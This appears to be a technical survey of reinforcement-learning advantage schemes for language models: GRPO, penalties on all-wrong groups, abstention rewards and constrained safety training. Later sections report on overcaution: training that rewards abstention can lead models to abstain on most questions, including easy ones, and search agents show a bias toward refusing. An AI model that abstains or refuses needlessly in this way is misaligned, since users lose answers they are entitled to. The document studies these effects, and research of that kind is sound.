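Over all groups, the sign advantage gives an average update of 2∇p. Dr. GRPO gives (1 − 1/G)∇p, which points in the same direction but comes entirely from mixed groups. On a problem with a 5% pass rate and groups of four, all-wrong groups supply 43% of the sign advantage's average update. Since the average direction is the same, the case for the sign advantage is that it uses more of the samples.

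Nie and colleagues compared it with group averaging on the Qwen3.5-9B model. They call their baseline method DrGRPO, but it divides by the standard deviation, so the table lists it as GRPO. The last row comes from a separate test on 200 of the GSM8K questions, with random sampling and up to 512 tokens per answer.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | Sign advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, groups of 4 | 25.5% | 28.4% | 73.8% |
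| GSM8K, groups of 8 | 25.5% | 81.7% | 85.8% |
| MATH-500, groups of 4, one run | – | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| MATH-500, groups of 8, three runs | – | 32.3% | 29.3% |
| GSM8K, sampled answers | 81.4% | 85.3% | 93.2% |

The 45-point gap in the first row is real but unusual. Each update used only four groups, and in the one GRPO run that Nie and colleagues logged in detail, 69% of the groups were unanimous. If groups were independent, almost a quarter of the updates would have had no mixed group. Doubling the group size nearly closed the gap.

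The last row also suggests that the untrained model could already solve most of these problems. Much of the jump from 25.5% may therefore come from learning to give answers in the expected format or length. On MATH-500 with groups of eight, the sign advantage did worse than GRPO on average and varied widely. It scored 43.4%, 21.4% and 23.2%, while GRPO stayed between 32.0% and 32.8%.

The smallest model tested, with 2 billion parameters, scored 17.4% both before and after 200 steps. Nie and colleagues say this is because it almost never produced a correct answer on most problems. In the formula, the contribution of all-wrong groups depends on ∇p, which is close to zero when p is close to zero.

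### Where the removed probability goes

A penalty lowers the probability of a response without specifying what should replace it. For a softmax policy, a penalty of 1 on a sampled option lowers its logit by one minus its probability and raises each other option's logit by that other option's probability, so the logits of the most likely alternatives rise fastest. Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland analyzed this effect in 2025, and *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) summarizes it as probability moving toward alternatives the model already favors.

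In the example with rare refusals, suppose all eight responses in a group happen to be A, and each gets a penalty of 1. A single update with a step size of one has this effect:

| Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful response A | 60.0% | 40.3% |
| Less harmful response B | 39.9% | 59.6% |
| Refusal | 0.1000% | 0.1003% |

A loses almost 20 percentage points, and nearly all of them go to B.

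Penalties are also weak where the policy is most certain. If the policy agrees to help with a harmful request 99.9% of the time and refuses otherwise, penalizing eight agreements in a row lowers the logit for agreeing by only 0.001 and raises the logit for refusing by the same amount. Doubling the chance of a refusal would take about 250 such updates. That is still better than GRPO, which would never change that chance. Penalizing every response also makes the opening words that all the harmful responses share less likely, whereas advantages that add up to zero give those words no net push.

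In mathematics, the likely alternatives are often good. In Nie and colleagues' sampling test, the untrained model solved 97.2% of the questions at least once in 100 attempts. That may explain why training only on mistakes can work. Xinyu Zhu and colleagues tried this in 2025, with a reward of −1 for wrong answers and 0 for correct ones. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (Feng, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method could beat standard ones when a model gets many attempts per problem. But when a policy reliably complies with a harmful prompt, its likely alternatives are mostly other ways of complying.

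Wang and colleagues examined the effect over whole training runs by measuring whether each update had made the final model's responses to held-out prompts more likely. When training used only negative examples, the updates steadily made those responses more likely, so the penalties did steer the model in a consistent direction. In GRPO, the negative updates mostly worked against the positive ones, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that negative updates keep the policy exploring. An all-wrong group has no positive updates to work against, so it probably behaves more like the negative-only case.

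### Penalties that depend on confidence

Feng and colleagues try to control where the removed probability goes by penalizing mistakes more when the model is more confident in them. All-wrong groups were common when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with 16 responses per problem, making up nearly 45% of groups early in training and about 35% at the end.

LENS measures confidence by the average probability of a response's tokens. The method comes from treating the policy as a model of which answers are correct and fitting it to the observed successes and failures. In an all-wrong group, the most confident response gets a reward of −1/G and the others get smaller penalties. The software then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and multiplies the result by 0.25.

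That subtraction makes LENS relative again. If four wrong answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, their rewards are −0.250, −0.200, −0.159 and −0.125. The final advantages are −0.017, −0.004, +0.006 and +0.015, so the update reinforces the two wrong answers the model was least sure of. This is a reasonable way to search for a solution to a mathematics problem, but on a harmful prompt it would make less common ways of complying more likely.

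Averaged over two runs, LENS did raise the Llama model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 54.1% to 56.6%, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's from 67.1% to 68.6%. In a separate run on other data, changing only the all-wrong groups raised the Llama model's accuracy from 56.9% to 58.1%, and the full method raised it to 58.6%.

### Penalties that spill over onto correct answers

A wrong answer often shares most of its steps with a correct one, so penalizing it can also make the correct one less likely. This is called likelihood displacement. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, looked for it in GRPO. For each mathematics problem, they started from the same model, made one update and measured how the probability of the correct responses changed.

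On some problems, that probability barely rose or even fell. When Deng and colleagues set all negative advantages to zero, the probability rose several times as much on many of them. The affected problems tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right, or right answers in the wrong format. But removing the penalties throughout training lowered average performance by 1.3%, so the penalties did more good than harm.

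Those tests used only mixed groups, where the correct responses also make the shared steps more likely. In an all-wrong group, nothing offsets the penalty on a correct first step, so the penalty undoes the benefit of giving a half-right answer partial credit. For harmful prompts, the same penalty would make the model less likely to give a useful warning that appears at the start of several otherwise harmful responses.

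### How the baseline's level affects exploration

Raising the baseline changes the expected update little, if at all, but it can change where training ends up. Chung and colleagues tested this with three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that strongly favored the worst one. They compared baselines half a point above and half a point below the one that minimizes noise, so that the updates were equally noisy in both cases.

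With the low baseline, some of the 15 runs settled permanently on the option worth 0.7. A low baseline gives most sampled options a positive advantage, so the policy repeats whatever it tried first. When the baseline is high, most sampled options get a negative advantage and the policy keeps trying others. All 15 runs with the high baseline reached the best option, though they could take longer.

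These runs used the natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for how sensitive the policy is to each parameter. It makes much larger updates to rare options than the ordinary gradient does. Chung and colleagues found similar behavior with the ordinary gradient, although in that case they could prove that it converges to the best option. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that, for the natural gradient, using the policy's average reward as the baseline works by making updates less aggressive, and that lower noise can't explain the benefit.

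This is a better argument for CoRPO's threshold than the one Garg and colleagues emphasize. They point out that GRPO's baseline falls below the policy's true average reward in about half of all groups, which makes the advantages too high. But the baseline is too high about as often, so the errors cancel on average. A raised baseline can stop the policy from committing early to a poor option. In a group of harmful responses, that would keep the policy from settling on B before it had sampled a refusal, provided it eventually samples one.

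Nan and colleagues' results also suggest some benefit for exploration. On the 2025 AIME, NGRPO raised the share of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved on a single attempt from 10.0% to 10.9%, and the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts from 53.3% to 60.0%. The second gain is only two problems out of 30. They also combined the results for all numbers of attempts into one score and added the parts of the method step by step:

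| Version | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.33 | 81.04 |
| With the imaginary response, mixed groups only | 29.56 | 83.85 |
| With separate clipping limits as well | 30.54 | 84.37 |
| With all-wrong groups as well | 31.28 | 86.09 |

NGRPO's separate clipping limits restrict negative updates more tightly than positive ones. Most of its improvement came before the all-wrong groups entered training, so larger penalties in mixed groups contributed more than learning from them did. Increasing the penalties further, by using four imaginary successes instead of one, lowered the AIME score to 28.85, close to GRPO's.

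### Evidence that all-wrong groups do harm

The strongest evidence against penalizing all-wrong groups comes from Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They trained two models on mathematics with four responses per problem and tuned each method's settings separately. Their plain REINFORCE gives correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1 with no baseline, so it is identical to the sign advantage. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks.

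| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| REINFORCE with +1 and −1 | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| Correct answers only (RAFT++) | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| REINFORCE without unanimous groups | 56.4% | 28.5% |

To find the cause, Xiong and colleagues changed one part of REINFORCE at a time on the Llama model. Dropping the groups in which every response was wrong raised training reward the most, while dropping only the all-correct groups helped little. They conclude that GRPO's main strength is that it drops all-wrong groups, whose updates they describe as noisy and misleading.

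The noise comes from the all-wrong groups. On a problem with a 5% pass rate, they supply 43% of the average progress, but each group pushes at full strength against whichever wrong answers it contains. Most of that push only moves probability from one wrong answer to another.

In their experiments, subtracting the group's average didn't improve the reward on its own and moved the policy further from the original model, even though it also gives all-wrong groups an advantage of zero. Ignoring all-wrong groups therefore can't be the whole reason for GRPO's success. The improvement from dropping them may depend partly on keeping the full +1 for correct answers in mixed groups.

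Reusing old samples adds another risk. According to *ReSPO* (2026), clipping does not limit the penalty on a response that has become more likely since the policy sampled it. The weight of that penalty grows in proportion to the response's probability, and such penalties can dominate repeated updates. Nan and colleagues saw some runs collapse when they trained with fixed advantages of −1 for wrong answers and +0.1 for correct ones, but other runs with the same method stayed stable.

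Xiong and colleagues thus reached the opposite conclusion from Nie and colleagues about the same advantage with the same group size. Batch size probably explains much of the difference. Xiong and colleagues sampled 1,024 problems at a time, so GRPO always had mixed groups to learn from, whereas Nie and colleagues used four problems per update. Developers usually train models with batches closer to the larger size, so Xiong and colleagues' result is the better guide for most runs.

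The two methods that clearly gained from all-wrong groups both used small advantages. NGRPO's penalty is about a third of the sign advantage's, and LENS's advantages add up to zero. But size isn't the only factor. In Nie and colleagues' tests with groups of four, cutting the penalty in all-wrong groups to −1/4 and also weakening the advantages in mixed groups lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 45.9%.

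The experiments that trained on all-wrong groups all used mathematics, where the model was often capable of producing a correct answer. Engineers who penalize every response to a harmful prompt should therefore check what the policy writes instead. If the original harmful response becomes less frequent, the policy may have started to refuse, or it may have switched to a version of the harm that it rarely wrote before.

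## Putting an acceptable option into the comparison

If one response in the group is acceptable, it scores above the group's average, so training shifts probability toward it and away from the others. Penalties alone don't provide that direction. Most research on this concerns factual questions, where the acceptable option is to abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". For a harmful request, the acceptable option is to refuse.

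### One abstention among seven wrong answers

Suppose a policy gives seven wrong answers to a question and abstains once. A wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention scores 0, so the group's average is −0.875. The abstention gets an advantage of +0.875 and each wrong answer gets −0.125. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into +2.65 and −0.38, the same advantages GRPO gives when one answer is correct and the other seven are wrong.

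The gap between a wrong answer and an abstention now shows that the policy would have done better not to answer, which the comparison could not show before. The abstention works like the outside option in Rho and Lee's reward model, except that the policy has to sample it.

If a correct answer scores +1, and a group of G responses has C correct answers and W wrong ones, its average reward is (C − W)/G. An abstention then has an advantage, before any scaling, of

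(W − C)/G.

The update therefore favors abstaining whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. With one correct answer, six wrong ones and one abstention, the abstention gets an advantage of +0.625 and the correct answer gets +1.625, so both become more likely.

The expected update has the same threshold. Let p be the chance that an answer is correct and u the chance that the policy abstains. Answering earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, and abstaining earns 0, so abstaining is better when p is below one half. The policy's average reward is (1 − u)(2p − 1), and the softmax formula gives the expected change to the abstention's logit:

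u · (0 − (1 − u)(2p − 1)) = u · (1 − u) · (1 − 2p).

The last factor is positive when p is below one half. The first two make the change very small when the policy almost never or almost always abstains.

### TruthRL's three-level reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train models with this reward of +1, 0 and −1. It compared this with a two-level reward that gives −1 to both wrong answers and abstentions, and also tried other rewards for abstaining. If an abstention earns *a*, it beats answering when the probability of a correct answer, *p*, is below (1 + *a*)/2, so each reward for abstaining implies a different break-even point. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

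| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance of success | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (two-level reward) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 (TruthRL) | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstentions rise with the break-even point, as the theory predicts. TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than half and gave more correct ones than the untrained model. On the hardest questions, which almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time. Without retrieved documents, training lowered average accuracy over four benchmarks only slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%, but reduced wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%.

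Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gives the highest truthfulness score, which they define as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. That score counts an abstention as 0, just as the training reward does. If an abstention counted for half a point instead, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward depends on how much worse a wrong answer is for the user than no answer.

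### An abstention reward that follows difficulty

Wei and colleagues also tried giving +1 for abstaining on questions that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts. This slightly lowered the average truthfulness score, which they attribute to the fixed labels, since the model's knowledge changes during training. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, estimate the difficulty from the current group instead. If p̂ is the share of correct answers among the responses that attempt one, they set the ideal reward for abstaining at

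1 − 2p̂.

The advantage of abstaining is the loss it avoids, 1 − p̂, minus the gain it gives up, p̂, where p̂ is the fraction of attempts that succeed. This is +1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed.

Using this number as the reward caused a problem, because it also moved the group's average and standard deviation. On hard questions, that reduced the advantage of the rare correct answers. In a test with the Llama model, average accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%. TIAR therefore keeps the three-level reward, computes the GRPO advantages as usual and only then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention. For the group with one correct answer, six wrong ones and one abstention, p̂ is 1/7 and the three rules give these advantages:

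| Rule | Correct answer | Abstention | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | +2.33 | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| Changed reward | +1.90 | +1.55 | −0.58 |
| TIAR | +2.33 | +1.61 | −0.54 |

Pan and colleagues criticize TruthRL for using the same 50% threshold on every question, but their method, TIAR, has that threshold too. The sign of 1 − 2p̂ and the sign of TruthRL's advantage both depend on whether wrong answers outnumber correct ones. TIAR therefore pushes harder in the same direction as TruthRL. Because TIAR adds its term after subtracting the average, the advantages no longer add up to zero.

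The experiments used 656 training questions, groups of eight and one run per method. Pan and colleagues tested the models on AbstentionBench, which includes questions with false premises, missing information or no known answer. They measured F1, which combines how often a model abstains when it should with how often its abstentions are justified. TIAR scored a higher F1 than TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets, and the two methods had about the same accuracy (72.6% to 72.7%).

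A result of 17 out of 31 is close to chance. According to the abstract, TIAR had the best F1 in five of six categories. But the detailed results cover one dataset per category for each of two models, and in those twelve comparisons TIAR led alone in three and tied for first in two. Adding 0.3 times the correction gave worse results than adding all of it or none, which suggests considerable noise between runs.

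### Training for a chosen threshold

A developer may want the policy to answer only when it is, say, 85% likely to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) puts the required confidence τ into both the prompt and the reward. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 − τ, a wrong one gets −τ and an abstention gets 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, its average reward is p − τ, so answering is better than abstaining only when p is above τ.

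Qwen3-14B was trained in four ways, with three runs of each, using thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. The policy wrote eight responses each time it was given a question, and the baseline for each response was the average reward of the others in its comparison group. The table gives results on 2,000 TriviaQA questions, averaged over two thresholds not used in training, 0.65 and 0.85.

| Arm | Responses compared | Thresholds per question | τ in the reward | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Average score |
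|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two groups of 4 | One | As in prompt | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.009 |
| B | One group of 8 | One | As in prompt | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.001 |
| C | One group of 8 | All three | As in prompt | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| D | One group of 8 | All three | Always 0.75 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 |

All four arms did far better than the untrained model, which answered 79.4% of the questions and scored −0.141. But a policy that always abstains scores 0, and only arm C beat it. Larger groups, more varied thresholds and a reward that follows the prompt all helped on average, but each effect changed sign between runs, so the differences between the arms are uncertain. On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, all four arms scored below zero.

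The policies barely responded to the requested threshold, τ. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by 2.0 percentage points in arm C and by 2.2 points in arm D, where the reward had never depended on τ. Terven and colleagues point to one possible reason. If all eight responses are answers, a higher τ subtracts the same amount from every reward, and centering removes it. If exactly one response is an abstention, its advantage is τ minus the success rate of the other seven. When two of those seven are correct, the advantage is +0.36 at a threshold of 0.65 and +0.56 at 0.85. The threshold therefore affects the update only in groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

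Leaving the policy unchanged worked better in this study. Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector to estimate the probability that each of the original model's answers was correct, and showed only answers for which it exceeded τ. The selector approved 30.9% of the TriviaQA answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong, for an average score of +0.042. On NQ-Open, the selector also scored below zero.

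### When the policy never samples the acceptable option

None of these rewards can reinforce an abstention that the policy doesn't produce. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave a 2-billion-parameter model the option of answering "I don't know". The untrained model chose it 6.6% of the time on multiple-choice medical questions, where it was listed as a fifth option, but only 0.03% of the time on open-ended mathematics problems. At that rate, about one in 400 groups of eight answers would include an abstention. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, the model never abstained on the mathematics test and got 34% of the problems wrong.

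They then added a supervised warm-up, in which the model learned to imitate training examples before reinforcement learning. In a random 30% of the examples, "I don't know" replaced the correct answer. After the warm-up and reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, the model abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems and got 26% wrong. It solved only 35%, compared with 66% without the warm-up. Random labels teach the model to abstain without teaching it when to do so, and reinforcement learning didn't correct this.

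Starting from a balanced policy can work better. *Mem-π* (2026) trains a model to decide when to generate a memory for an agent and when to abstain. When the abstention rate started at about 50%, it settled between 21% and 39% within roughly 100 steps, depending on the benchmark. When the special token for abstaining started at near zero probability, its use rose slowly to about 21% and never reached the level of the balanced version. This fits the factor u · (1 − u), which is largest when the policy abstains half the time.

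### Inserting a response

Engineers can also help the policy produce an acceptable response to the prompt by adding a hint, or by showing the policy its failed attempt and asking for a revision. Or they can put a reference response written by a person or another model directly into the group. Beacon, a safety training method, uses safe reference responses.

The policy gradient assumes that the current policy sampled every response from the original prompt. If a policy refuses once in a thousand attempts and engineers insert a refusal into every group, the refusal appears a thousand times too often. The standard correction multiplies the refusal's contribution by the ratio of the two frequencies, here 0.001. This restores the correct expected update, but it also makes the refusal's effect on the policy as small as it was without the insertion.

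A supervised loss avoids this by not following the gradient of expected reward. The loss is −log π(y | x) for the chosen response y, and minimizing it raises the response's logit by one minus its probability, however rare the response is. In the three-option example, one supervised step of size one raises the refusal's probability from 0.1% to 0.45%, whereas penalizing harmful response A raised it to only 0.1003%.

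Reference solutions can be terse or differ in style from anything the policy would write, so a policy trained to imitate them may memorize them without learning to find solutions itself. Training the policy on prompts that include hints teaches it to rely on help that users won't provide.

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by having the policy write a solution with help and then training it to give that solution without help. The first epoch has no hints. If all the ordinary responses to a problem fail, the software reveals one more segment of a reference solution in the next epoch, and if at least one succeeds, it hides a segment. The policy writes a new solution from a prompt that contains the hint, a previous response and the checker's feedback. If the new solution scores higher than every ordinary response, the software adds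 a supervised loss for it on the original prompt. The ordinary responses still go through GRPO.

Three results explain how this helps when a whole group fails:

- With K ordinary responses, Kₕ hinted ones and success rates of p and s, the method recovers a correct solution from a failed group with overall probability (1 − p)^K · [1 − (1 − s)^Kₕ]. Hinted attempts are a better use of computation than extra ordinary ones exactly when s is greater than p. With four of each, p = 0.01 and s = 0.30, the chance of finding at least one correct solution is 77%, compared with 8% for eight ordinary attempts.
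- Learning the accepted solutions raises the success rate on the original prompt if the supervised loss falls by more than a mismatch term. This term is the KL divergence between the accepted solutions and the policy's own successful ones, so it is small when the accepted solutions resemble what the policy would write.
- In a simplified model with one prompt and two possible responses, the expected time for plain GRPO to reach a target success rate grows at least in proportion to 1/p. With hints that work often enough, it grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. If the initial success rate is one in a million, GRPO with eight responses at a time needs at least 125,000 visits to the prompt on average.

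In a simulation, GRPO solved 99.1% of easy test problems and none of the hard ones. The new method solved 99.5% of the hard ones. It accepted only about seven hinted solutions per run, but these were enough because the same difficult steps recurred across problems. The reference solutions contained deliberate errors, and training directly on them reached only 12.8%. Accepting every hinted solution did about as badly. Always showing the full reference left the policy at chance level (1%) once the hints were removed.

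On a 3-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 26.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 19.7% for GRPO and 21.8% for the best earlier method that uses hints. These averages don't show how much of the gain came from problems on which every ordinary response failed.

The acceptance rule is also relative, because it only requires a hinted response to outscore the group. With pass-or-fail rewards, a hinted solution can beat a failed group only by being correct. But in Phan and colleagues' examples, a wrong answer scores 0.1 in the right format and 0 in the wrong one, so the rule would accept a wrong answer just for its format. On a harmful prompt with graded scores, the rule could accept a response that scored −0.85 because the others scored −0.90 or less, and the policy would then learn to imitate it. Engineers can prevent this by also requiring the hinted response to meet a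 fixed standard.

### When abstaining becomes too attractive

All these methods require the designer to know which option is acceptable. Sometimes the designer can arrange this. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) took the passage that answers a legal question out of the documents supplied to the model, so they knew that abstaining was right. But on ordinary questions, whether to abstain depends on what the policy knows, and whether to refuse a request depends on whether it is really harmful.

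Rewarding abstention can also teach a policy to abstain when it shouldn't, which *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls the abstention trap. Early in training, most of the mixed groups that included an abstention contained no correct answer, so the update kept reinforcing abstention before the policy had learned to answer better. On the NaturalQuestions dataset, TruthRL's reward cut an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's wrong answers from 55.3% to 11.5%, but its correct answers also fell, from 38.7% to 34.9%. A model trained only for correctness got 56.3% right. With TruthRL's reward, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 83% of the questions.

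KARL gives +1 for abstaining only if no response in the group is correct, and −1 otherwise. It also begins with a stage in which wrong answers and abstentions get the same reward on many questions, so groups without a correct answer have no effect on training there. Trained this way, the Llama model gave 42.7% correct and 16.7% wrong answers. It gave more correct answers than with TruthRL's reward, but also more wrong ones. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports a related bias toward refusing in agents that search for information, because refusing takes one step while searching takes many. Its method lowers the reward for refusing on questions the agent can often answer.

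The tests by Jha and colleagues suggest that a model will abstain on most questions once the break-even point exceeds its accuracy. Their smaller model answered 47% of the medical questions correctly. With a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, the break-even point is 37.5%, and the model abstained 7% of the time. With a reward of 0, the break-even point is 50%, just above its accuracy, and it abstained 78% of the time. At +0.3, it abstained on every question.

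Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* how this can spread to questions the policy answers well. If answering everything loses points on average, training lowers the model's overall tendency to answer, and this affects easy questions too because they share the model's parameters. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easy and hard questions chosen to meet this condition. On 500 easy questions unseen in training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right at least 94% of the time. In a control run that ignored the rewards from hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

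Once the policy almost always abstains, little can make it answer again. A group of eight abstentions gives no signal, just like a group of eight wrong answers. The KL penalty doesn't help, because its pull toward the original model shrinks with the same factor, u · (1 − u), as the reward's. Discarding these groups and drawing more only reduces the number of updates; Che and colleagues prove that the expected change per sampled response stays the same. Meanwhile, the average reward rises toward zero, so training appears to be making progress. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly and started answering again only after more than 6,000 steps.

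GRPO's division by the standard deviation also changes the threshold for answering when most responses abstain. Suppose a wrong answer loses 4.5 points, so that answering is better than abstaining only above an 82% chance of success. If seven of eight responses abstain, a lone wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point or 4.5, and a lone correct one gets +2.65. The policy therefore learns to answer whenever its chance of success is above 50%.

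The collapse isn't inevitable. TruthRL and TIAR use a penalty of 1, which puts the threshold at one half, and answering may not have lost points on average in their training data. Che and colleagues also made the model's first token determine whether it answered or refused, so free-form refusals may behave differently.

The proposed remedy removes abstention from training, so the model must answer every question and report its confidence. The reward combines a bonus for correct answers with a penalty for the squared error of the reported confidence. The software applies the confidence threshold only after training. With the same mixture of questions, the share of questions the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

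## Keeping the absolute standard in a separate signal

Developers can also keep the group comparison and measure acceptability separately. In constrained training, a second score, called the cost, measures harm, and the developer limits the policy's average cost. When the average exceeds the limit, the software gives the cost more weight. Training then responds to the absolute level of harm, but the cost still affects the policy through the advantages, which limits its effect when every response in a group is unacceptable.

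### A cost model with a zero point

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought constrained training to language models. For each pair of responses, their annotators judged separately which was more helpful and which was more harmful. They also labeled each response safe or unsafe, so both members of a pair could fail. A reward model learned from the helpfulness comparisons. A cost model learned from the harm comparisons and the labels together, by minimizing

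−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁·C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂·C(y₂)),

where C is the cost, y₁ is the more harmful response, and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one.

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, so adding 3 to both costs would change only the other two terms, which push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Dai and colleagues interpret each label as a comparison with an imaginary response on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. This imaginary response serves the same purpose as the outside option in Rho and Lee's model. Over three rounds of training, the cost models ranked 74–76% of test pairs correctly and classified 85–96% of test responses correctly.

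### A limit on the average

Ideally, no response would cost more than zero. As *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains, that is hard to achieve with a neural network because it covers every possible response, so many methods limit the average instead. Training then maximizes

average helpfulness − λ · (average cost − limit),

where λ is the multiplier. The software adjusts λ as training proceeds, most simply by the rule

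λ ← max(0, λ + η · (average cost − limit)).

Suppose a harmful response scores 1 for harm and a safe one 0, the limit on the average score is 0.10, and the step size η is 0.5. While 30% of responses are harmful, λ rises by 0.1 per update. If the share drops to 5%, λ falls by 0.025 per update. The developer chooses an acceptable rate of harm, and training adjusts the weight λ to reach it.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B this way for three rounds. Human labelers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. Each round also added new labels, and later rounds added prompts from people who had tried to break the model, so the multiplier doesn't account for the whole drop. A narrower test compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none of the fixed weights balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

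An average can hide serious failures. If 90 responses cost −2 each and ten cost +5 each, the average is −1.3, well below a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes successors to Safe RLHF that replace the average with stricter conditions, such as a high-confidence guarantee or a constraint on the whole distribution of costs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy may break the limit while the multiplier is still adapting.

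A limit can even let a safe model become less safe. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) applied Safe RLHF to Llama3-8B-Instruct, which already resisted most attacks. The attack success rate rose from 1.4% to 14.4% on one benchmark and from 7.5% to 41.3% on another. Safe RLHF was a rival to their own method, so they may not have tuned it as carefully. But we would also expect this result if the model started below the limit, because the multiplier would then fall and training would mostly favor helpfulness.

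### What survives centering

The limit is a constant, so it cancels out of the advantages. It affects the policy only through λ, which multiplies only the differences in cost between responses.

If a group has two safe responses and six harmful ones, all equally helpful, then without division by the standard deviation the safe responses get an advantage of +0.75λ and the harmful ones get −0.25λ. Tripling λ therefore triples the pressure toward safety. If all eight responses are harmful and have equal costs, every advantage is zero at any λ. Such groups keep the average cost high, which raises λ, but the extra pressure applies only to other groups. It affects the prompt whose responses were all harmful only through the parameters that prompts share.

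If the eight harmful responses differ in helpfulness, the update makes the most useful set of harmful instructions more likely, whatever the value of λ. If they differ slightly in harm, a higher λ strengthens the push toward the least harmful one. In the three-option example with rare refusals, a higher λ would increase all three expected changes by the same factor.

Safe RLHF uses PPO instead of GRPO, but by the baseline proof its expected update has the same limitation.

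### When normalization cancels the multiplier

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can remove even the effect of the multiplier λ on mixed groups. If the reward on a harmful prompt is 1 − (1 + λ)·p, where p is the judge's estimate of harm, the gaps between rewards and their standard deviation both grow by a factor of 1 + λ, so the division cancels that factor. Han (2026) points out in *Safety as a Budget* that every such group then gets advantages of ordinary size, whatever the multiplier is.

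When helpfulness also varies, the cancellation is partial. Suppose a group of four responses has helpfulness scores of 0, 0, 4 and 4, and one response at each score is harmful. The table shows how much higher a safe response's advantage is than that of a harmful response with the same helpfulness score, both in this group and in one where all four responses are equally helpful and two are harmful.

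| Rule | Helpfulness varies, λ = 1 | Helpfulness varies, λ = 3 | Helpfulness equal, λ = 1 | Helpfulness equal, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Combine, then normalize | 0.49 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Normalize separately, then combine | 2.00 | 6.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |

Under the middle rule, tripling λ multiplies the penalty for harm by about two and a half in one group and leaves it unchanged in the other. It also weakens the reward for helpfulness in the first group by 18%, because both terms share a divisor. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this shared divisor and recommends the last rule, which normalizes the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers.

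Separate normalization restores the multiplier's effect, but the multiplier then enlarges differences that the division has already magnified. At λ = 3, the least harmful of the four responses that scored between −0.95 and −0.90 would get a cost advantage of +4.17.

### GDPO and rewards with a condition

A month earlier, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) had proposed normalizing each reward separately when training with several at once. With two responses and two pass-or-fail checks, GRPO gives the same advantages whether one response passes one more check than the other or two more. GDPO normalizes each check separately and adds the results, so a lead of one check gives +1 and −1, and a lead of two gives +2 and −2. (The paper's figures are 0.71 and 1.41 because it uses a slightly different standard deviation.) GDPO then normalizes the advantages across the batch to keep their size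 stable.

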